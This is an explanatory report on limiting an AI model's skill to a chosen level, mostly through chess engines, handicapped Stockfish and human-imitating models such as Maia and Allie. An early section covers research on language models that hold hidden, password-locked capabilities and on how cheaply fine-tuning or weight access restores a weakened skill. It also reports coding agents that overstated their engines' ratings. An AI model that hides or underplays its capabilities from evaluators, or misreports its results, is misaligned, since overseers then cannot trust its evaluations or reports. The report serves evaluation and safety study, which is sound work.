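# Capping an AI model's skill at a chosen level: methods, evidence and limits

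## What it means to cap a skill, and how to tell whether a cap is deep

Capping an AI model's skill means limiting how well it can perform a task to a level below what it could otherwise reach. People who play chess against a computer mostly want an opponent they can sometimes beat, and a program that plays a pupil to train teachers may need to make the mistakes a pupil would. In dual-use fields such as virology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge serves defence and attack, a developer may want a model that is excellent in general but mediocre at a few things.

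Chess is the simplest case. Stockfish, a free, open-source chess program, has the usual design: a search function looks ahead through possible moves, and an evaluation function scores the positions the search reaches. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, traces this design to Claude Shannon and Alan Turing around 1950. Stockfish is far stronger than any human. Its developers write in their FAQ that rating it on the human scale has become almost impossible, because a person would first have to win or draw a handful of games against it. But anyone can make it play like a club player by typing a built-in command followed by a number. At 1500, according to Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, it plays like a person who has moved beyond the beginner stage. At 3190, the highest setting, it is stronger than the world champion.

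The number 1500 is a target level, the performance that a model shows by default. A cap is an upper limit on what anyone with a stated kind of access can get out of the model, however hard they try. The 1500 setting is not a cap, because the next user can type 3190. A method can also provide a cap without a target level. For example, a developer who removes virology from a model's training data may put expert virology out of reach, but can't choose the level at which the model ends up. The cap matters far more than the target level for virology, whereas a chess opponent needs only a target level.

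Keren measured how few full-strength moves are enough to defeat a handicap. Two engines set to 1500 played each other, while a third, set to 3190, replaced a few of White's moves. Without help, White averaged 0.515 points a game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. One well-timed strong move raised the average to 0.705, and two raised it to 0.822, over a million games in each case. Timing mattered more than the number of strong moves, since five at random moments gave only 0.585. A limit on average play therefore does little if the engine can still play at full strength at the moments that decide the game.

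### Stating a level as a number

The settings 1500 and 3190 are Elo ratings, after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The rating system predicts a player's expected score, which is the probability of a win plus half the probability of a draw. For players A and B with ratings R_A and R_B, the expected score of A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads by 200 rating points, the exponent is −200/400 = −0.5. Ten to that power is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is about 0.76, so A should score roughly 76% of the available points. The formula can also convert a score into a rating lead. White's score of 0.822 in Keren's games corresponds to a lead of about 266 points, about 10 of which come from moving first, even though both players were set to 1500 throughout.

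The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a rating locates a player within a pool of opponents and does not measure the quality of the moves, which can change while ratings stay the same. *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) reports that in 3.9 million tournament games, the share of draws rose from about 24% before March 2020 to about 28% after September 2021, while the distribution of ratings hardly moved. Stronger players draw more often, and by that measure a rating of 2000 in the later period matched one of 2144 in the earlier period. Ben-Moshe and Genesove attribute the change to better chess engines improving nearly everyone's play at once, which is plausible, though they did not observe who used an engine. An instruction to "play at 1500" is therefore incomplete unless the developer also specifies the pool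 and the date.

An engine's own scale can also mislead. Stockfish has a second control with levels from 0 to 20, and *Mixture of Masters* (2026) gives level 5 a rating of about 2,204, already above most club players. Outside games, skills usually have no rating, and developers state a level as the share of test questions a model answers correctly.

### What a model shows and what it can do

Language models have no strength command, and the gap between their ordinary and best performance is harder to see. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) informally distinguish exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model *exhibits* a capability if it answers well across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that does not itself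 supply the skill. In their example, translating single French words into English, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to imitate a professional translator but cannot include a French–English dictionary, because the dictionary would supply the translations.

Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if some prompt brings it out but the developer or auditor does not know that prompt. Bringing out a capability, by prompting or by further training, is called elicitation.

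*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead defines a model as having a capability if its *average* score, over a range of questions and prompts, stays well above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. That definition suits a user who wants to know whether a skill is dependable, but it is the wrong test for a cap. A model that fails under 999 prompts and succeeds under the thousandth has a low average score, but it is not capped once somebody finds the thousandth prompt.

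A low score cannot establish that a skill is absent, because testers try only some of the prompts that could reasonably draw it out. A model may also score low without deliberately hiding the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, so a tester who opened that way would have underrated those models. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) note many cases in which people drew previously latent capabilities out of models, sometimes long after release.

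### Where the skill comes from

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, a person or a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers generally use both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning after pretraining, and call them together post-training.

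A model seems to acquire most of its skill in pretraining. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) took the open model Olmo3-7B at several stages of training and adapted it to GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Their best score was 1.1% starting from random weights and 67.6% starting from the pretrained model. Post-training raised the best score of another model, SmolLM3, from 58.4% to 82.8%, but its larger effect was to reduce the amount of information that had to be added for strong performance. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed about five million bits to reach its best score, while after post-training anything beyond ten thousand bits made little difference. Part of post-training's effect may be an artefact, since both models' post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

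If this is right, a developer who weakens a model after pretraining starts with a model that already has the skill. The change may destroy the skill or only make it harder to reach, and the default score will look the same in both cases.

### Who is trying to get it back

How much the leftover skill matters depends on what an outsider can do with the model. Many users can only send it text, through a chat window or a programming interface, and receive text back. The developer keeps the weights, can filter inputs and outputs, and can close an account. Greenblatt and colleagues' definition of possessing a skill is the right one for this case because it covers whatever a clever prompt could extract.

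Some companies also sell a fine-tuning service. A customer uploads training examples, the company trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer then sends prompts to that copy. This lets the customer change the model as well as prompt it, although the customer never sees the weights and the company can inspect the uploads. Greenblatt and colleagues explicitly exclude from their definition skills that fine-tuning could easily bring out.

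Someone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, delete any filter that ran alongside it and edit its parameters directly, all without supervision. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a thief could obtain those of a closed one. Every Stockfish user is in this position, which is why its strength setting limits nobody. A cap on a language model may work against people who can only send prompts but not against people who have the weights, so any claim that a model "is capped" needs to specify the kind of access.

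### Recovery cost

If a cap has to hold against people who can train the model, its depth is best measured by comparing the data and computing power needed to restore the skill with what it would take to teach the skill to a similar model that never had it. The cap is thin if a handful of examples brings the skill back, and deep if restoring the skill takes about as much data and computing power as teaching it from scratch.

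The comparison rests on a difference between eliciting a skill and teaching one. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent skill and an absent one can start from identical scores, and that both can improve with training. To separate them they count how much a model learns on the way. Before each training example, they record how surprising the model finds the correct answer, in bits (the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to that answer). From this they subtract the average surprise that remains on fresh examples once training is over. The sum of these differences is the excess description length:

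EDL = Σ [loss on example *i* before training on it − final test loss]

Suppose two models both start at 2 bits of surprise per answer and end at 0.1. If the first model's surprise drops to 0.1 after a single example, its total surprise above that final level is 1.9 bits. If the second model's surprise falls in a straight line over 10,000 examples, the total is about 9,500 bits. Both models would have the same scores before and after, so you couldn't distinguish them from those scores alone.

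Donoway and colleagues use toy models to explain why the gap can be so wide. When a model already contains several ways of responding, training only has to provide enough evidence to pick the right one, and one well-chosen example may rule out all the others. A model that lacks the material must be trained on each piece of it. If a task involves 1,000 separate concepts and the examples arrive at random, it takes about 7,500 examples on average for every concept to appear at least once.

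Experiments on real models fit this account. *Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and that training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Deliberately hidden skills can be just as easy to recover. When Greenblatt and colleagues locked skills behind a password, one demonstration was often enough to restore most of the performance on tasks with long answers.

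The comparison model matters as much as the reduced one. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses it to set a scale for methods that make a trained model lose a skill and keep it from relearning. Ordinary unlearning, which alters the weights of the finished model, scores 0, and a model whose training data never contained the skill scores 1. But a model that scores 1 may still learn the skill quickly. One with excellent general biology and no virology might pick up a good deal of virology from a few textbooks, so an attacker who has the textbooks could easily undo a deep reduction. The ratio shows whether the skill is still in the model, but the protection depends on the absolute amount of training needed to teach the model the skill, which probably falls as models get better at learning.

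The difficulty of recovering a skill also depends on how much of it someone wants back, so a single figure for that difficulty means little without the level of performance reached. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task, given a model's weights, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score with those weights. By this measure, a reduction is thin if that program is far shorter for the reduced model than for one that never had the skill. They searched for short programs by writing prompts, selecting training examples and supplying new parameters, which roughly match the kinds of access above. Prompts gave the shortest programs and modest gains, while the longest programs supplied new parameters. Before adaptation, the pretrained models in their study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, took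 Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. Reaching 78.4% took a program of around 151 kilobytes, nearly 300 times as long.

All such figures measure the program's length and leave out the work of finding it, so a short program may have taken a lot of computing to discover. Nobody can calculate the true minimum length, so every measured length is an upper bound. A developer can prove that a reduction is thin by restoring the skill once with little effort. The evidence that a reduction is deep is a series of failed attempts to do this, and it is only as good as the methods used.

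## Weakening a strong game engine with search limits and deliberate errors

The two ways to make a strong chess engine play badly are to give it less time to search and to make it pass over the best move it has found. Stockfish offers both, and the chess site Lichess combines them.

### Searching less

Stockfish searches in rounds, looking one half-move ahead (one move by one side), then two, then three, until it reaches a limit. The operator can set that limit as a depth in half-moves, a number of positions or a time in milliseconds, according to *UCI & Commands*, Stockfish's reference for the text commands that control the engine.

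Depth is a loose measure of how much the engine searches, because it skips most of the possible moves. According to Stockfish's developers, version 15.1 examines an average of about 1.5 moves per half-move at high depths, out of the 20 to 40 usually available. It can therefore miss a short checkmate that a complete search of the same depth would find. With a time limit, the engine plays better on a faster computer because it searches more positions in the same ten milliseconds. A limit on positions avoids both problems because it fixes the amount of search directly, whatever the computer's speed.

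None of these limits corresponds to a set Elo rating. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) notes that there is no generally accepted conversion from Stockfish's search depth to Elo.

### Choosing a worse move on purpose

The second control, Skill Level, runs from 0 to 20 (full strength). Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that at lower levels the engine keeps at least four candidate moves, adds a partly random bonus to the scores of the weaker ones, and plays the move with the highest total. It makes this choice at a search depth of one plus the level, so level 0 chooses after one half-move of search and level 10 after eleven. *Mixture of Masters* says the levels do not change search depth. Both descriptions can be true, because the engine may keep searching after it has picked its move.

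A forum post by amchess, in *Stockfish randomicity*, reproduces the code for the bonus:

bonus = [w × (best score − this move's score) + d × r] / 128

Here w is a "weakness" number that grows as the level falls, and r is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1. The spread d is the difference between the best and worst candidates' scores, capped at one pawn. The cap appears in a July 2026 code change listed in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) on Next Chess Move, a site that tests development versions of Stockfish.

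Suppose a search returns four moves, with scores in hundredths of a pawn, and w is 120. The spread is 60 − (−30) = 90. With one invented set of random numbers, the choice goes like this:

| Move | Search score | Bonus for being worse | Random number r | Random bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0 | 20 | 14 | 74 |
| B | 45 | 14 | 75 | 53 | 112 |
| C | 20 | 38 | 110 | 77 | 135 |
| D | −30 | 84 | 64 | 45 | 99 |

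The engine plays C, which is 0.4 of a pawn worse than A. The first part of the bonus closes 120/128 of every gap, so D starts about 6 points behind A, and the random part can add as many as 84. Over many draws, the engine would play A about 28% of the time and D about 20%. If w were 84, it would play A nearly half the time and D about 3%.

The first part grows with the size of the mistake, so the rule can select very large ones. If the opponent has just captured a rook and only one candidate move recaptures, that move might score 50 and the others −450, −480 and −500. With w at 120, the engine would play one of the three losing moves about 40% of the time, although almost any club player would recapture without thinking.

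### Turning a rating into a level

UCI_Elo, the setting behind the 1500 and 3190 in Keren's games, is a second way of setting Skill Level. It has no effect until the operator switches on another option, UCI_LimitStrength. The engine then places the requested rating R on a scale from 0 to 1 and converts it to a fractional level:

e = (R − 1320) / 1870

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.3114

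The result cannot go below 0 or above 19. A requested rating of 1,500 gives level 1.5, 2,000 gives 4.2 and 2,500 gives 6.8, so most of the rating range lies in the bottom third of the levels. *Mixture of Masters* quotes official estimates that follow the same pattern, with ratings of about 1,320 for level 0, 1,468 for level 1 and 2,204 for level 5. Level 20 is only about 1,000 points above level 5.

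The minimum UCI_Elo setting in an earlier version of Stockfish was just the rating that the engine achieved at Skill Level 0, according to a reply in the user discussion *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?* A beginner who wants a weaker opponent needs a modified engine.

Lichess uses Fairy-Stockfish, whose Skill Level goes down to −20, for its eight computer levels. A forum answer in *How strong are the stockfish levels?* lists the settings for them. Level 1 is Skill Level −9 with a depth of 5, level 5 is Skill Level 7 with the same depth, and level 8 is full strength with a depth of 22. The answer also gives ratings, from under 400 for level 1 to over 2800 for level 8, but its writer admits to more or less making up the lowest three. It rates level 5 at 1500, while Stockfish's own conversion would put Skill Level 7 above 2500. The depth limit must account for part of that difference, and the rest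 may come from the different rating scales or from guesswork.

The negative levels may also change the kind of mistake the engine makes. If w rises above 128, the first part of the bonus more than closes the gap between the worst candidate and the best, so the worst starts ahead. That could explain a level 2 game against a beginner that Blass describes in *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, in which the computer seemed to play many random moves, missed a checkmate in one and later lost. However, this is only one game, and Blass did not know how the level worked.

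### How accurate the labels are

The ratings were reasonably accurate under the conditions in which Stockfish's developers set them. Joost VandeVondele's note introducing UCI_Elo, in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019), reports a tournament among 17 settings from 1375 to 2837, with 60 seconds per side plus 0.6 seconds a move. Every setting finished within 45 points of its stated rating, and 15 of the 17 were within the margin of error.

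VandeVondele described the result as "mostly about internal consistency", because the scale was only weakly tied to outside ratings. He anchored the scale by giving one other engine, goldfish, a rating of 2000, roughly its place on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rank engines by their games against each other. A second outside engine finished about 200 points above goldfish in the tournament, but the difference on the CCRL was 300. Stockfish's developers have since recalibrated the scale using games with 120 seconds plus one second a move, still with a CCRL list as the reference. A setting of 1500 therefore represents strength relative to a pool of engines at that speed, not to people rated 1500.

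The labels become inaccurate under other conditions. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, Acher and Jézéquel (2026) had AI coding agents write 34 chess engines and needed to know how strong the engines were. On their hardware, Stockfish played at about 2050 when set to 2400 and about 2150 when set to 2600. Both labels were hundreds of points too high, and the two settings were about 100 points apart instead of 200.

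This mattered because many of the agents had estimated their engines' strength by playing them against handicapped Stockfish, usually with 50 to 200 milliseconds a move. One engine, written in assembly language, had a claimed rating of 2481 but an independently measured rating of 1403. When Acher and Jézéquel repeated the original tests for 11 engines, nine came out within 150 points of the first claim. Yet the repeated ratings averaged 348 points above the independent ones, partly because the repeated tests relied on the same faulty Stockfish labels. Playing too few games and using very fast time limits also contributed to the agents' errors.

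### Three settings that do not fit one scale

Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed check in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*. They were mainly studying whether the best chess opening depends on playing strength, so they needed to know whether their strength settings really differed. They ran Stockfish 15.1 at requested ratings of 1320, 2000 and 2500, with 10 milliseconds a move, and played the settings against each other, alternating colours. The lowest setting actually ran at 1350, that version's minimum.

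To turn a score into a rating gap, one rearranges the expected-score formula. If s is the stronger side's share of the points,

gap = −400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1)

The 2500 setting won 180 games against the 2000 setting, drew 15 and lost 5. That is 187.5 points out of 200, or s = 0.9375. Then 1/s − 1 is 0.0667, its logarithm is −1.176, and the gap is 470 points. The label promised 500, so this pair looks fine. The other two do not:

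| Match | Games | Wins, draws, losses | Score | Gap by label | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 against lowest | 200 | 200, 0, 0 | 100% | 650 | no finite estimate |
| 2500 against 2000 | 200 | 180, 15, 5 | 93.8% | 500 | 470 |
| 2500 against lowest | 400 | 369, 13, 18 | 93.9% | 1,150 | 474 |

The 2500 setting comfortably beat the 2000 setting but did worse against the lowest setting than the 2000 setting did. Luck does not explain this. The 2000 setting won all 200 of its games against the lowest, and a player who wins fewer than 98.5% of games has less than a 5% chance of doing that. The 2000 setting should therefore be at least about 700 points above the lowest, and the 2500 setting, which is 470 points higher still, should be almost 1,200 above it. With that gap, the formula predicts a score of 99.9%, so the 2500 setting should have dropped about half a point in 400 games,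 but it dropped 24.5. Flick and colleagues gave this pair twice as many games because an earlier run had also shown a surprisingly small gap between them.

They could not identify the cause. All 18 losses ended in checkmate after long games, averaging 155 half-moves, and games against the lowest setting averaged 116 half-moves at 2500 and 74 at 2000. They suggest that the random choice of moves may do more damage in a long game because it happens more often. The time limit may also have weakened the top setting. Version 15.1 converts 2500 to a level of about 13, at which the engine is supposed to choose a move after searching fourteen half-moves deep, and ten milliseconds may be too short to reach that depth. That would explain why the 2500 setting is weaker than its label, but not why it does worse than 2000 against the same opponent.

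Elo ratings assume that one number per player is enough to predict the results of every pairing. This assumption holds fairly well among people who make similar kinds of mistakes, but it is less likely to hold when one player's mistakes come from a random-number generator. A comment in *chess elo of random play* makes the same point about rating a player who moves entirely at random.

### What else moves the number

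Flick and colleagues also repeated their initial games on a laptop instead of a shared web server, using the same Stockfish version and settings. The share of draws rose from 1.1% to 18.8% at the lowest setting, hardly changed at 2000, and rose from 16.2% to 24.2% at 2500. The laptop's faster processor could explain these differences, but so could the newly written program that ran the repeat games. When the new program ran on a single-core cloud processor, the results were within 4.2 percentage points of the laptop's, which suggests that the program caused at least some of the difference.

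Limiting the number of positions an engine searches keeps processor speed from affecting its strength, but does not make the rating labels accurate. In a later experiment, Stockfish 19 searched 3,000 positions a move, with Black always set to 2000. Averaged over 18 fixed openings, Black scored 64.55% against White at 1800 and 46.97% against White at 2000. The formula above converts those scores to a 104-point lead for Black in the first case and a 21-point deficit in the second. Raising White's label by 200 points therefore raised its measured strength by about 125.

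A developer who wants an opponent that reliably plays at 1500 would therefore have to calibrate the engine on the hardware it will run on, at the time limit it will use, and against the kind of players it will face. The rating label can be a starting point, and is probably enough for casual play.

### Equal rating, different play

Even a well-calibrated setting matches a human player only in results. A player can reach a 1500 rating with steadily mediocre moves or by alternating excellent moves with absurd ones, and Skill Level tends towards the second pattern.

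An engine weakened only by limiting its search depth also plays differently from people. Cerioli and colleagues drew each position as a network, linking pieces to the pieces they attack or defend and to the empty squares they control. They used it to measure "tension", or how many threats are unresolved at once and how closely they connect. Tension stayed high for longer in 1,200 games between top engines than in 1,200 games between grandmasters, who tended to exchange pieces and simplify. The researchers also had Stockfish play itself at a range of fixed depths and placed the results on the same rating scale as human games. Tension rose with strength in both groups, but the engine's tactical play remained distinct from that of people at the same level. They did not test Skill Level, whose random errors have no obvious human counterpart. Engines trained on human games are a more natural choice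 for a sparring partner that makes human-like mistakes.

### Who can lift the handicap

Someone who plays a handicapped Stockfish through a website can send it only moves, and no sequence of moves changes its Skill Level. As long as the site controls that setting, the handicap limits the engine's average strength against that person, though the engine still finds and plays the best move some of the time. The site also has to keep the engine's running output private. Stockfish prints its evaluations and preferred lines as it searches, so a player who could read them might see a stronger move than the one it plays.

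Whoever runs the engine can remove the handicap with one line, by setting UCI_LimitStrength to false. If the operator has also lowered Skill Level, resetting it takes a second line. Restarting Stockfish with its default settings also restores full strength. None of this requires training data or any computation beyond the longer search. A player on the website can also get around the limit by downloading Stockfish and running it at home.

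## Training a game model on players of the target level

Another way to get an opponent that plays at 1500 is to train a model on the games of people rated 1500, a method researchers call imitation. The model learns the moves those players tend to make, including their mistakes, whereas a handicapped Stockfish finds a strong move and then plays a weaker one.

### The Maia models

The best-known example in chess is Maia, which McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020). They started from the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. AlphaZero's neural network suggests promising moves, and a search then looks further ahead from them. Maia's network instead predicts the next move a human would make, and it uses no search because adding one made the predictions worse.

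Maia consists of nine networks, each trained on the Lichess games of players in one rating band, with bands ranging from 1100 to 1900. Researchers usually test such networks by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's most likely move is the one the human played. Each Maia network predicted players at one level best, and its accuracy fell for players further above or below that level.

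The rate at which a weakened Stockfish matches human moves does not peak at a particular target rating. The Maia Chess team's introduction, *maia v1*, reports that even a Stockfish that looks only one half-move ahead matches the moves of 1900-rated players more often than those of 1100-rated players. The team describes the weakened engine's play as regular Stockfish chess with a lot of noise.

*Policies of Multiple Skill Levels for Better Strength Estimation in Games* (Kuboki, Ogawa and colleagues, 2025) notes that networks trained separately for each level can be inconsistent with one another, and that each is trained on only part of the available data. *Maia-2* (2024) used a single network for all levels, with the players' skill as an input. This network could also learn from games between players of different strengths. It predicted human moves better than the nine networks with fewer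 parameters, and the improvement was largest for advanced players and masters.

Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) introduced the latest version, Maia-3, in *Chessformer*. They tested it on 884,049 positions from Lichess blitz games, in which each player usually has three to five minutes for the whole game. Maia-3 matched 57.1% of the human moves, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. Its lead over earlier models grew with the players' ratings. Part of the gain came from giving the network the previous seven positions as well as the current one, since people's recent moves are evidence of their plans. Giving it 31 earlier positions brought no significant further gain.

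However, a single network is not clearly better than separate models. *ChessMimic* (2026) returned to separate models, one for each 100-point rating band, and predicted moves more accurately than Maia-2 in every band. Its accuracy was between that of the small and medium versions of Maia-3.

### Predicting moves and matching strength

Move-matching accuracy counts every position equally, but Keren's engine games showed that one well-timed strong move can strongly influence a game's result. A model could match nearly all of a player's routine moves and still be hundreds of rating points stronger or weaker because of how it plays a few difficult positions.

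The network gives every legal move a probability, and the operator also has to choose whether to draw a move at random in those proportions or always play the most likely one. Suppose players rated 1500 find the right move in some position 60% of the time and blunder the other 40%. Drawing at random reproduces the blunders, while always playing the most likely move removes them. The two versions would play at different strengths but have the same move-matching accuracy, because that accuracy is calculated only from the most likely move.

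Monroe and colleagues tested Maia-3 on prediction, not in games against people. Their results therefore do not show whether Maia-3, set to 1500, would score 50% against people rated 1500.

### Allie, and a test against people

In *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) ran that kind of test on a model called Allie. Allie treats a chess game as a language model treats a text, with moves in place of words. They started with the weights of GPT-2 medium, an older language model with 355 million parameters, and trained the model on 91 million blitz games that people played on Lichess in 2022. They discarded many of the lower-rated games so that each band of 100 rating points contributed about the same number.

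Each game in the training data begins with two tokens that give the players' ratings. (A token is one unit of a model's input, such as a word or, here, a move.) A separate token for every possible rating would have left few games to learn each one from. It would also have hidden the fact that 1500 is much closer to 1505 than to 2000. The designers therefore had the model learn only a weak token, representing 500, and a strong token, representing 3000. A rating k between them is a blend of the two:

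e_k = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, where γ = (3000 − k) / 2500

Each e is a list of numbers that the network reads as a token. For a rating of 1500, γ is 1500/2500 = 0.6, so the token is 60% weak and 40% strong. The operator sets Allie's level by changing k, without retraining. Maia-3 uses the same formula with endpoints of 0 and 5000.

Allie predicts three things from the moves so far: the next move, how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win. The predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.697 with the real ones. Allie also learned when to resign, doing so in 86.4% of the positions where the human player had resigned and in 0.1% of those where the player had carried on.

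The predicted thinking time controls how far Allie looks ahead. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out possible continuations one at a time and gradually concentrates on the moves that are turning out well. Each of these trials is a rollout. AlphaZero runs the same number of rollouts for every move, but Allie runs

N = c × t, rounded down,

where t is the predicted thinking time in seconds and c is a constant. If c were 10, a position that people think about for two seconds would get 20 rollouts, and one that takes them 15 seconds would get 150. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues chose c so that the average was 50.

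They then put several versions of Allie on Lichess, along with Maia, and collected 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people. A perfectly matched opponent would score 50% against everyone. To measure how far each system was from this, they sorted the games into bins 200 points wide, according to the human player's rating, and calculated the skill calibration error for each bin B:

SCE(B) = |SystemElo(B) − HumanElo(B)|

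HumanElo is the average rating of the people in the bin, and SystemElo is the system's rating, estimated from its results against them. All four systems below adjusted to the opponent's rating. Maia did this by switching to whichever of its nine networks was closest to that rating.

| System | Mean error | Maximum error | Rating against 1100-rated players | Rating against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
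| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie without search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie with 50 rollouts for every move | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie with adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

By the expected-score formula, a system 49 points too strong scores about 57% instead of 50%, a difference few casual players would notice. With an error of 351 points, the weaker side scores only about 12%.

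The error is an average over all players in a bin, so a small error does not mean that each player had an even game. The players also knew they were facing a program, and all the games were fast. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues expect slower games to be harder to model because there are fewer of them online to train on.

### Why imitation falls short of strong players

Without search, the largest errors came against the strongest opponents. Against players rated above 2400, Allie scored 11.1%, equivalent to a deficit of about 360 rating points, and Maia scored 12.5%. Maia fell short partly because its strongest network learned from players rated around 1900, but Allie had learned from much stronger players and fell just as far behind.

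Zhang, Jacob and colleagues also tested a version of Allie that always played the most likely move, with its rating fixed at 2500. It lost 75% of its games against players above 2400, so this did not solve the problem.

Strong players calculate the consequences of their moves, and a network that picks a move without looking ahead can only approximate the result. Adding 50 rollouts to every move raised Allie's rating against 2500-rated players by 182 points. Shifting the same amount of search towards positions that people find hard added another 210. With this adaptive search, Allie was almost 400 points stronger than without search, but its move-matching accuracy, the usual measure of prediction, rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

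*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) offers a way to reconcile that small rise with the finding that search made Maia's predictions worse. The search in this paper maximises the expected result minus a penalty proportional to the KL divergence, which measures how much the search's move probabilities differ from those learned from people. With a well-chosen penalty, the search improved on the best existing imitation models in both strength and prediction, in chess and in Go. If the penalty is too weak, the search presumably starts to favour moves that only an engine would play.

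### Why imitation can exceed its teachers

An imitation model can also turn out too strong. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small models on Lichess games by players rated no higher than 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models are called ChessFormer but are unrelated to the Maia-3 design of the same name. Their input was the moves as plain text, without the board or the players' ratings. The 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, higher than any player in their training data. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues call this transcendence, and it appeared only when the models almost always played the move they had calculated as most likely.

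Their proof explains why the choice of move matters so much. Suppose that k players supply the training data in equal shares, and that player i chooses moves with probabilities f_i. A model that learns this data perfectly ends up with the average of those probabilities:

f = (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_k) / k

If the model draws its moves in these proportions, its expected reward R is also an average:

R(f) = [R(f_1) + R(f_2) + … + R(f_k)] / k

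An average cannot exceed its largest member, so this model can't beat its best teacher.

Lowering the temperature removes that limit. Temperature, written τ, controls how strongly a model favours its likelier choices. The usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At a temperature near 0, the model chooses the likeliest move almost every time, which amounts to a majority vote among the teachers.

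Take two players who both find the right move in a position 40% of the time but make different mistakes when they miss it:

| | Right move | Mistake X | Mistake Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player A | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Player B | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Model at temperature 0.5 | 47% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Model at temperature 0.1 | 90% | 5% | 5% |

Each player usually gets the position wrong, but the right move is the only one they have in common, so it wins the vote.

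The vote fails if the players make the same mistake. If both chose the wrong move X 60% of the time, the model would also give X a 60% probability, and lowering the temperature would make it play X almost always. Its success rate would fall from 40% to nearly zero. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove that a model sampled at a low enough temperature outperforms every player it learned from if, and only if, it would do so by always playing its most likely move.

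They give two cases in which this condition holds. One is a single teacher who usually plays the best move and otherwise moves at random. The other is a group of specialists, each perfect in one kind of position and random in the rest. With three specialists and 30 legal moves, the best move gets about 36% of the probability, a third from the specialist who knows the position and a little from the other two. Every other move gets about 2%.

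The proofs assume unlimited data that covers every position. In real chess, most positions after about move 15 are new, so a model has to generalise from similar ones. To see whether averaging still worked, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues examined 100 games by the model with the 1000 limit. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised Stockfish's estimate of the model's chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, up from 22.6%. The gains were concentrated in relatively few positions, which fits Keren's finding about well-timed moves.

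The model with the 1500 limit did not outperform the players it was trained on. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that this was because its data was less varied. In their view, people rated 1000 play roughly like people rated 1500 with random errors added, but the same does not hold between 1500 and 2000. They found that players' choices in common positions did vary less as the limit rose from 1000 to 1300 to 1500.

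This explanation is plausible but rests on only three datasets, and variety could be measured only in positions that occurred often enough, which leaves out most of the middle of the game. The models were also small and had to keep track of the board from text alone. The two successful models also stopped at about 1500, so that rating may be near the limit of what such a model can do.

Each model's rating came from 300 games against handicapped Stockfish, whose levels the researchers had first rated by playing them against Maia. The first model's excess of roughly 500 points is larger than calibration error could explain. The second model's excess of about 200 points is less certain, because Stockfish's handicap can be an unreliable measure of skill.

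### The same problem in Go

Go players hold ranks instead of Elo ratings. Kyu ranks run from beginner to decent amateur, and lower numbers are stronger. Dan ranks are above kyu ranks and run from 1 to 9, where higher numbers are stronger. Like chess programs, Go programs overtook the best humans, so developers have the same difficulty making them play at a chosen level.

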